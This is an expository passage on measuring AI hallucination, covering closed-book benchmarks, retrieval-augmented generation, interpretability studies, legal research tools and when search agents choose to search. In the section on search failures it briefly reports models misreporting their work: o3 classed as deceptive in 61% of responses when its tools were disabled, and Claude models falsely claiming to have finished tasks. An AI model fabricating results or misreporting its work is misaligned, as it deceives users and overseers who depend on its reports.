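In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) of 46. It therefore answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. These calculated figures could be off by a point or two because the published ones are rounded.

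| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had a similar profile. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on *AA-Omniscience* for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

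Gemini 4 Argon, a sister model of Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon wasn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 came second by net score, with 48. The list predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

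Unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong guesses. A guess raises the expected net score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The company's overall ranking is stricter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 30%, a wrong guess subtracts 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 units. A right guess adds 10 units for accuracy but also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, which subtracts 0.3 × 12.5 = 3.75 units and leaves a gain of 6.25. The model breaks even when the guess is about 67% likely to be right.

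Anthropic also uses AA-Omniscience. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to a restricted set of users. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark's public questions and got a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the other scale. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, within the margin of error, and all other Claude models scored lower. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

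The net score hardly changed, so Mythos 5.1 must have given roughly as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good would have no preference between the two models. With the three-point deduction from the exam example, Mythos 5.1 would score clearly worse.

Mythos 5.1 scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 46, although they are two versions of the same model. Much of the gap probably arose because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable's safeguards also pass some requests to older Claude models, which may have written a few of its answers. The choice between public and private questions seems to matter little. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the two sets, and an average difference of 0.2 points. But the public set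 had only 600 questions at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and a net score from 600 questions has a sampling error of about six points in either direction.

Anthropic also has an internal test of difficult questions written by people, 100Q-Hard, which it runs without search. According to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the other 27% wrong, or 31% of the questions it attempted. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

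### Obscure things and invented things

All these tests ask about real things. In an experiment separate from their main benchmark, Fan and colleagues compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones. Bang and colleagues had also used questions about invented things.

The test had 350 short questions in five subjects. The geography, history and science questions were about extremely obscure or made-up facts. Half of the questions on art and research papers were about invented artworks or paper titles. The other half were about real but little-known ones, such as works that lesser-known artists had shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both halves used the same wording, so the only difference was whether the artwork or paper existed.

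The models abstained more often on the invented items and fabricated more about the obscure real ones. This seemed to hold regardless of subject. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title never appears in the training text, while an obscure real one appears just enough to give a guess some chance of being right. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that a half-familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal. If Harrowmere were a real village with two mentions on the web, a model would probably be more likely to invent an architect for its clock tower.

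A test that uses only invented items would therefore make models look more cautious than they are. Most users ask about things that exist, and the risky questions are often about a small company, a local politician or a minor paper. The experiment has only 50 questions in each category, and it doesn't show whether a model recognised that an invented painting was fake or just found the title unfamiliar.

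Reasoning had no consistent effect on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. This complicates *AbstentionBench*'s finding that training for reasoning lowers abstention. The effect may depend on what developers reward during that training. Fan and colleagues also saw much more abstention on these short questions than in long answers, so a model's abstention rate in one format is a poor guide to its rate in the other.

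### From a score to an inclination

It is tempting to read a closed-book score as a measurement of what training left behind. But a wrong answer needs both a gap in the model's knowledge and a decision to answer anyway. Roughly,

Wrong share = share of questions not answered correctly × hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.1 didn't answer 32% of the questions correctly, and in 69% of those cases it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions. For Gemini 4 Carbon the figures are 41% and 11%, so it was wrong on 5%. If Fable 5.1 kept its knowledge but declined as readily as Carbon, it would be wrong on only 3.5% of the questions. With Carbon's knowledge and its own hallucination rate, it would be wrong on about 28%. So nearly all of the difference between the two models' error rates comes from what they do when they don't have the right answer.

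The hallucination rate measures a model's inclination to guess better than accuracy or the wrong share does, but it has flaws. It leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct answers. It also counts false memories as guesses, even if the model read the wrong date many times in training and has good reason to be confident. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, the 32% that Fable 5.1 did not get right and the 41% that Carbon did not. The questions left for a strong model may look easier than they are.

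Asking the same question many times helps to separate these cases. If a model gives a different architect each time, it is probably guessing, and if it gives the same wrong one each time, it probably has a false memory. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) estimates knowledge from repeated answers, much as Gekhman and colleagues did. The researchers concede that many factors influence the estimate, so they keep all their settings fixed. Repeating questions also takes more computation, and most public leaderboards ask each question only once.

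The prompt can matter as much as the model. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess if unsure. Its weights were the same both times, so it makes more sense to think of its inclination to guess as a range that instructions can move than to treat either result as the true one. Closed-book scores are comparable only if the instructions were the same, which is a reason to trust one organisation's comparison of many models more than figures from several companies' system cards.

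A model trained with a search engine may have learned to respond to an unfamiliar name by looking it up. When a test removes the search tool, the model may guess because its training taught it no other response. Its closed-book score would then exaggerate how much it guesses when it can search. The score could also understate this guessing, since a model that detects it has no search tool might answer more cautiously than usual. OpenAI's work on errors from memory should reduce the problem for GPT-5, but a smaller developer that expects its model always to have search has less reason to train for both situations.

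A finished model's score also cannot show which stage of training caused the behaviour. OpenAI changed far more than one thing between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, for example. Experiments that change only one part of the training, like those with unsolvable mathematics problems, are much better evidence about causes. Closed-book scores are more useful as a warning to developers. A drop in abstention between two versions of a model, such as the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, shows that something in the new training made the model readier to answer, which is worth investigating.

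### Do these tests misrepresent real products?

People who dismiss closed-book scores have a reasonable complaint, because almost nobody who asks ChatGPT a factual question cares how it would have answered without the internet. On SimpleQA, search raises a model's accuracy from 55% to 95%. A developer might sensibly build a small, cheap model that remembers little and searches well, and it would rank low on closed-book tests because of a limitation its users hardly notice. Relying on the ranking may even lead someone to choose the wrong product. Someone choosing between o3 and o4-mini for writing biographies with search would have picked o3 based on the closed-book scores, and would have got slightly more errors.

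Karozieminski's newsletter post *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* calls GPT-5.5 the worst of the leading models for citation work because its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But finding and citing sources normally involves search, which the test forbids. The 86% is also a share of the questions that GPT-5.5 failed to get right, so it isn't the chance that any given citation is wrong. The post may still be right about GPT-5.5, but showing that would require a test of citations.

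A product with search still gives many answers without it. OpenAI says that many API requests don't use browsing, and models in chat products skip the search when they're confident of the answer. Those answers can account for a disproportionate share of fabrication. In the example at the start of this section, only 10% of the answers came from memory, but they accounted for 4 of the 8.5 percentage points of fabrication, or nearly half.

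To test what models do when search fails, OpenAI gave them questions that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return error codes. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which it had trained to admit when it couldn't complete a task. This test is closer to real use than an ordinary closed-book test because the model is supposed to have working tools. o3's tendency to make up answers when its tools fail is what one might expect from its 24.2% error rate on biographies written from memory, but two results for one model don't prove a link.

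Different kinds of fabrication don't always change together. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations of Mythos 5.1, in which other models put it through a wide range of scenarios. It misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models did, and it was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more willing to guess on the closed-book questions in AA-Omniscience, so neither that benchmark nor the investigations alone would have shown both changes.

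A closed-book score is a poor predictor of how often a search product will be wrong, but it is a good way to detect changes that search would hide. Publishing results with and without search, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, helps readers both estimate the product's error rate and detect such changes. The charts would be more useful if they also gave the share of answers for which the model searched. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether o3's error rate on biographies fell from 24.2% to 5.7% because the model looked up nearly everyone or because it looked up mainly the people it would otherwise have got wrong.

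## How retrieved documents change an answer

Some systems search before every answer. In a company's help desk, for example, a program may pick passages from the manuals and paste them above each customer's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is the simplest setting for studying how documents affect fabrication, because the model doesn't decide whether to search.

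### From the archive to the answer

Suppose the town archive of Harrowmere holds thousands of pages, and someone asks what year builders finished the clock tower. A program has already split the pages into short passages, and an encoder (a small neural network) has turned each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. A second encoder turns the question into a vector. The program ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the question's and copies the best few into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from both the question and the passages.

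The archive's only record of the right year is a footnote that reads "Completed in 1891". If the program splits the page between the footnote and the paragraph about the tower, the passage with the footnote won't mention a tower and will probably rank low. The council page about the foundation stone has "clock tower" and "1887" in the same sentence, so it will rank near the top.

The name and the standard formula come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and gave each passage a weight for the question at hand:

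Weight of a passage = exp(passage vector · question vector), scaled so that the weights add up to 1

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The model reads the question with each of the top k passages separately, and the formula averages the outcomes:

P(answer) ≈ sum over the top k passages of [weight × P(answer given the question and that passage)]

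Say the council page has a weight of 0.7 and the passage with the footnote 0.3. Given the council page, the model assigns a probability of 60% to 1887 and 5% to 1891. Given the passage with the footnote, it assigns 5% to 1887 and 90% to 1891.

P(1887) = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

P(1891) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305

The system answers 1887, even though it retrieved the right passage and the model read it correctly. If the passages had equal weights, 1891 would have won with 0.475, against 0.325 for 1887. Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that repeats the averaging for each piece of the answer, so one passage can supply the first words and another the next. Most current systems put all the passages into a single input and leave the weighing to the model, so there is no longer a formula that gives each passage's weight.

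Copying a date from a passage is safer than recalling it because the model only has to find the date in its input, and does not need to have stored it in training. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the word being written, specialise in copying, and they can copy the date of an obscure tower just as well as that of a famous one. Whoever runs the system can also correct an answer by correcting the archive, without retraining the model.

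An early retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 44.5% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google. A model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval answered 34.5% correctly, although the text generator in the retrieval system had only 400 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues also asked people to compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written with retrieval and the other without. People judged the clue written with retrieval to be more factual in 42.7% of the pairs, and the clue written without it to be more factual in 7.1%.

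In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster and colleagues reported that human raters found over 60% fewer hallucinated replies when a chatbot retrieved Wikipedia passages before replying. Chatbots then invented facts far more often than current ones do, so the percentage doesn't apply today, but retrieval still reduces hallucination.

Even with retrieval, the system still drew on what it had learned in training. When it wrote a clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on a passage for the first word of a title such as *The Sun Also Rises*, then finished the title without depending on any particular passage. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question, it still got 11.8% of those questions right. A program that can only quote from passages would have scored zero on those questions, but it also couldn't invent a name that wasn't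 in the passages.

### Passages that don't settle the question

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated failures of search from failures of reading. They call the supplied text sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The council page is about the right tower, but it is insufficient for questions about the tower's architect and year of completion.

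Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the questions in three datasets, after checking that its labels agreed with people's 93% of the time on 115 difficult examples. Passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, even though its makers had picked the web pages by hand to support the answers. The figure was about 44% for both HotpotQA and Musique, whose questions often require combining several facts. Raising the limit on the supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) made almost no difference. The researchers didn't try to optimise the search, and a better search engine would find more.

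What matters for fabrication is what the model does next. Joren and colleagues ran Mistral 7B, a small open model, with and without passages:

| Questions | Setting | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | From memory | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | With passages | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | From memory | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | With passages | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

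On Musique, the retrieved passages more than quadrupled the number of correct answers but reduced wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points. Most of the gain came from a drop in abstentions. Among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining rose from 68% to 83%. On HotpotQA, that share fell from 89% to 83%, and wrong answers fell by 16 points. The documents supplied knowledge in both cases but didn't reliably make the model more likely to decline when it lacked an answer.

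Larger models showed a similar weakness on 115 human-labelled examples. The passages had enough information to answer 63 of the questions but not the other 52. Each cell gives the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
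| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

In counts, 19 of Claude's 21 wrong answers came from questions with insufficient passages, as did 21 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 30 and 8 of GPT-4o's 16. Better search would have helped Claude a great deal, but half of GPT-4o's errors would have remained because the passages for those questions already held an answer. These numbers are small and the models date from 2024, but the split is useful to anyone who runs such a system because the two kinds of error need different fixes.

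Joren and colleagues also report that retrieved documents made models abstain less, reducing Claude's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is appropriate, because a model with the answer in its input has no reason to decline. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where declining to answer from memory is sensible. Claude's 52% is hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy table, which shows it answering between 51% and 64% of each set correctly. It could not also have abstained on 52% unless the two figures were scored differently.

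Declining to answer whenever the retrieved passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers. On the three larger sets, the leading models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the passages contained one fact the model lacked, and the model supplied the rest from its training. Joren and colleagues struck a better balance between answering and declining by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. This raised the share of correct answers, among the questions the models answered, by 2 to 10%.

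Fine-tuning Mistral to abstain made it abstain less often. The training set was 2,000 Musique questions, with "I don't know" as the right answer to a fifth of them. Afterward, the model abstained on only 1 to 2% of new questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The other four-fifths of the training examples may have mainly taught it to give an answer.

### When memory and document disagree

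A passage can also state an answer plainly and contradict what the model remembers. The test *ClashEval* creates such conflicts by giving models documents that contain either the right answer or a wrong one. *ClashEval* (2024) counts how often the model follows its memory and how often the document, in cases where only one of them is right:

| Model | Follows a wrong document over correct memory | Follows wrong memory over a correct document |
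|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All five models relied on the document far more than on their own memory. This is useful when the documents are good, and it explains why retrieval corrects so many errors of memory. But a bad document can make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly on its own. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), a review, describes the same pattern in later benchmark results, where models relied heavily on the retrieved text whether or not it was correct. The problem is worse on the open web than in a company's own manuals, since anyone can publish a web page.

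According to *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026), systems often retrieve relevant evidence and then ignore it. This "evidence override" occurred at a rate of 28.4% on medical questions and 42.3% on HotpotQA, compared with only 7.0% and 5.8% for failures of the evidence itself.

The two findings may be compatible. In *ClashEval*, one document states one answer, and the model has only to accept or reject it. HotpotQA questions often need facts from two passages, and a model can miss the connection without its memory overriding either passage, so "override" may be the wrong word for some of these errors. A relevant passage may also lack the information needed to answer the question. Joren and colleagues judged the passages insufficient for more than half of their HotpotQA questions, so some of the evidence that systems seem to ignore may not have settled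 the question.

*Facet-Level Tracing* found that strictly instructing a model to use only the retrieved documents made it perform worse than it did without retrieval in 30% of cases.

### Misreading and embellishing

Even when the document is correct and complete, a model can distort it or add to it. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests for this by giving the model a document and asking for a long answer based on it. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Three models acted as judges. They first decided whether a response dealt with the user's request, which it had to do to be eligible, and then whether the document supported it. The first step stops a model from scoring well with a short, evasive reply.

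*The FACTS Leaderboard* instructed its prompt writers to avoid creative tasks, expert knowledge and mathematical reasoning. The remaining tasks are mostly summarising, rewriting and answering questions, so a model that fails has probably misread the document or gone beyond it. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early ranking with 83.6%, which means it fell short on roughly one response in six even with the relevant document in its input.

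That score comes from the first version of the benchmark, which a second version has since replaced. The new version keeps the same prompts but uses new judge models, so a difference between an old score and a new one may come from the judges. Google DeepMind (2025) published results for 15 leading models on the new version in December 2025. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google both runs the benchmark and competes on it, although a private set of questions and detailed documentation reduce the concern. A high rank also doesn't show how well a model searches, since the benchmark gives every model the right document.

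How often a model adds unsupported statements depends strongly on the task. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked statements that the supplied text didn't support. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Llama 3 8B, the annotators found hallucination in 22% of the summaries, 52% of the answers to questions and 88% of the texts written from structured data.

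Structured data gives a model facts without sentences, so the model has to write the connecting prose itself. An entry such as "clock tower, 1887, foundation stone" easily becomes "the townspeople gathered in 1887 to celebrate their new clock tower", though the entry mentions no celebration. A model writing a summary starts from finished sentences and can stay close to them. These rates come from an old, small model and would be a poor estimate for a current one, but the ordering of the tasks is plausible for any model that writes fluent prose from bare records.

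### What happens inside the model

Researchers have examined the inner workings of language models to find out why they depart from a text they have been given. A model produces each word through a series of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including the retrieved documents, and a feed-forward network adds associations learned in training. Both add their output to the same running total.

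*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) scores reading and recall separately. The reading score measures how similar the word the model writes is to the average of the 10% of the document's tokens to which an attention head gives the most weight. The recall score measures how much the feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next word.

When Llama 2 7B was tested on RAGTruth, the reading score was higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The recall scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated answers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be those that copy. These heads usually attended to the right part of the document, but the information was lost before the model produced the word.

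The correlation could have many causes, so Sun and colleagues also interfered with the model. They added noise to the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward networks they suspected. Both changes made truthful answers less likely, and by much more than the same changes to other heads and layers. When they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the suspect networks, GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the answers as somewhat more truthful. They also found that the model made better use of the document when it had already learned the answer in training than when it hadn't and hallucinated. If that holds more widely, models use documents least reliably for obscure facts, which are the ones people most need documents for.

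Later researchers have questioned what the scores measure. Sun and colleagues built a detector from them and reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75 for Llama 2 7B. An AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Dubanowska and colleagues then got an AUC of 0.71 without using any information from the model, by labeling every text written from structured data a hallucination and every other text truthful.

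The detector may therefore have been recognising the task, since texts written from structured data are so often wrong. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran it on one task at a time, it scored 0.64 on answers to questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on texts from structured data. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50 on a second dataset. Other detectors that use a model's internal activity did about as badly on data they had not been trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that the recall score seems less informative when the text comes from a different model.

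This is a bigger problem for the detector than for the explanation. A real sign of hallucination can be too faint or too variable to catch single errors. The interventions don't depend on the mix of tasks in the way the detection scores do, but they cover only one small model.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, support the general idea behind *ReDeEP* with different measurements. They object that nobody had checked whether the *ReDeEP* scores track the use of documents and memory. To measure how much a model uses the retrieved documents, they swap them for random ones and record how much its predictions change. If the predictions barely change, the model wasn't using the documents. To measure how much the model relies on memory, they look at how late in its layers it settles on the next word. The measures behaved as expected in tests on four models. For instance, the memory score rose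 when the model had no documents.

In this study, models tended to hallucinate when they made little use of the documents and relied heavily on memory. The study's detector reached an AUC above 0.9 on the HalluRAG dataset. The measure of document use is convincing because it tests the documents' effect directly. The measure of memory use is less convincing, since a model might also settle on an answer late because the question is hard.

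Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied the moment when a model writes the number of the source it is citing. Correct citations came with stronger feed-forward activity, which doesn't fit a simple contest between reading and recall. They suggest that memory can confirm what the document contains, and that errors arise when the parts of the model that handle reading and recall fail to work together. In a model with 3 billion parameters, correct citations went with the two parts pushing in the same direction, while in one with 8 billion, the parts contributed different information. The study limits the earlier account without refuting it, because choosing a source number is a different task from stating a fact, and the results rest on 301 citations from the smaller model and 572 from the larger.

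Models seem to draw on memory even while reading a document, and in some small open models, relying on memory too much seems to cause answers to depart from the text. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains the errors of large commercial models. *ClashEval* gives some reason for doubt, because those models rarely stuck to a wrong memory when a document contained the right answer.

### Legal research tools

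Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy systems that retrieve documents, partly because general chatbots had invented court cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the leading legal products in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025; preprint 2024). They wrote just over 200 legal questions and registered them before testing, so that they couldn't adjust the questions to the results. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise. They checked the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

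LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, hallucinated on 43%. A low hallucination rate didn't always make a product useful. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, but Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or no answer to more than 60%.

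The gain over GPT-4 was 26 percentage points for the best product and 10 for Westlaw. Retrieval may not account for all of it, because the products also differed from plain GPT-4 in their instructions and possibly in the underlying model. The remaining errors resemble the failures in the laboratory tests. Retrieval is difficult in law because a case can match the question perfectly and still be useless if a higher court has overruled it or if it binds only courts in another state. When given a question based on the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI answered as if this were true and invented further details.

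Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found Westlaw's tool to be about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask. The Stanford questions were deliberately harder than everyday legal research, so both figures could be right, but outsiders can't check the company's test. Thomson Reuters had also objected that the first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI instead of the Westlaw product meant for such research. The researchers said the company had denied them access to the Westlaw product. They added it once the company gave them access, and it did worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

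LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that the linked citations would be free of hallucination, not that the answers would be perfect. Most buyers would take "hallucination-free" to promise much more. The company can keep its promise by having a program check that every link leads to a real case, even if the model has misread the case.

The tests date from 2024, and the companies have had time to replace both the models and the search behind them, so the percentages shouldn't guide a purchase in late 2026. A law firm can still use the method before buying, by writing its own questions, including some with false premises and some about overruled cases, and reading the sources behind the answers.

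## When a model searches and when it answers from memory

The legal research tools search before every answer. A general chatbot usually has a search tool that it can use or leave alone, so the model makes choices that a fixed program makes in simpler systems. If someone asks when builders finished Harrowmere's clock tower, the model has to:

1. judge whether it already knows the answer
2. write a query if it doesn't, such as "Harrowmere clock tower completed"
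3. choose which results to open
4. read those pages and look for the year
5. decide whether to answer, search again or give up

Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times, and developers call a model that works this way a search agent. Errors can occur at every step. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) describes a model that needed to find out who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and found a later chief executive. A model looking for the president of Mozambique in 1996 wrote a good query but relied on a 1975 newspaper article about the country's first president. When asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model found a list of host cities that included Paris but still answered Tokyo.

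The answers about the foundation and Mozambique were wrong, but the models didn't invent them, because they match pages the models had found. The initial judgement about whether to search matters most for fabrication. A model that doesn't search has only its memory, and if that lacks the answer or is out of date, the model can only guess or abstain.

### How often four models searched

Kale tested this judgement in August 2026 on four models with built-in search. Each could search up to twice per question, and the instructions didn't mention searching. Of the questions, 783 were about facts from before the models' training data ended, such as who held an office in a given year, so a model could in principle answer all of them from memory. Another 288 were about who holds such a role now, and the answers had changed since training, so memory could only supply an outdated name.

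The table shows how many answers were right and how often each model searched. The search rates for past facts come from adding up the paper's counts of individual answers.

| Model | Past facts, search off | Past facts, search on | Current facts, search on | Searched: past facts | Searched: current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 78% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 87% | 91.0% |
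| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 84% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 77% | 93.9% |

The models searched for most of the questions they might have answered from memory. But they skipped the search for 6% to 12.5% of the questions where memory was useless, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. GPT-5-mini skipped the search on 36 current questions, which account for about 40% of its 91 errors on that set. Skipped searches account for under a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the same set.

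For the past facts, Kale also compared each answer with the one the same model gave with search off. These counts cover only questions on which the model searched.

| Model | Stayed right | Corrected by search | Left wrong | Made wrong by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 218 | 246 | 117 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 210 | 295 | 143 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 215 | 309 | 109 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 202 | 262 | 110 | 28 |

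By these counts, search corrected nine to fourteen answers for each one it made wrong. Only the row for Claude Haiku 4.5 agrees with the accuracy figures in the same paper. The row for GPT-5 implies 418 wrong answers from memory, but an accuracy of 75.5% would mean only about 192. The counts for the three models other than Claude Haiku 4.5, and the search rates derived from them, are therefore doubtful.

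Haiku's row shows how well it chose when to search. It searched for 95% of the questions it had got wrong from memory and 75% of those it had got right. It answered the remaining 102 from memory and got about 22 wrong. With search on, it made 198 errors in all. About 176 of them came after a search, so searching every time would have fixed at most about one in nine.

Two annotators looked for the causes of such failures. On past facts, a poor query caused half or more of them for every model. On current facts, outdated or weak pages caused about as many failures as poor queries did. Misreading a good page was the rarest cause in both sets, at 7% to 17%. (These are rough figures, and GPT-5's three shares for current facts add up to 107%.)

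Answers were also less accurate after two searches than after one. Haiku was right on 78% of past facts after one search and 35% after two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searches do harm, but a model probably searches again when its first search finds nothing, so harder questions could also explain the difference.

In a further test, the model no longer chose whether to search. A separate program ran a Google search for every current question and gave the model a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Part of the gain came from never skipping a search. GPT-5-mini scored 68% when it chose whether to search and 88% with the program. If it had searched every time and done as well as it did when it chose to search, it would have scored about 78%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, searching every time would account for only about 4 of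 the 22 points gained. Better queries may explain the rest, or Google may have found better pages than the search engines built into the models' services.

### Overconfidence, rewards and costs

A model that is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look it up. The effect is easy to see with a simple scoring rule. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts 0.05 for each search to account for time and money. If a search leads to the right answer 85% of the time, searching earns

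0.85 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.80

points on average. The model should answer from memory only when its chance of being right is above 80%. Now suppose it rates its chance at 90% on a question where it is really 40%. It skips a search that would have more than doubled its chance. Making searches free would only raise the threshold to 85%, and the model would still skip this one. In this example the misjudgement does the damage, and the price of a search hardly matters.

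Reinforcement learning could correct the misjudgement, since skipping the search earns 0.40 on such questions and searching earns 0.80, but only if the practice questions included enough of them. Scoring by the final answer also gives full credit to a model that guesses first and then searches to confirm the guess.

We can only guess how much of this happens in commercial models. Kale found that models skip necessary searches, but asked for confidence ratings only on past facts. It is therefore unknown whether the models had high confidence in their outdated answers or failed to identify the question as being about the present. Anthropic found that familiar names suppress a default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A similar signal might suppress a search, though that study was about refusals.

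The effects of price, delay and training penalties on searching are equally uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per thousand searches, or about one cent per question in these tests, so delay may matter more than price. GPT-5-mini searched a second time on 98 of the 252 current questions where it searched, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 8 of 262. Different training rewards or different search engines could explain this gap. To show that training has an effect, researchers would have to compare copies of one model trained with different penalties for searching.

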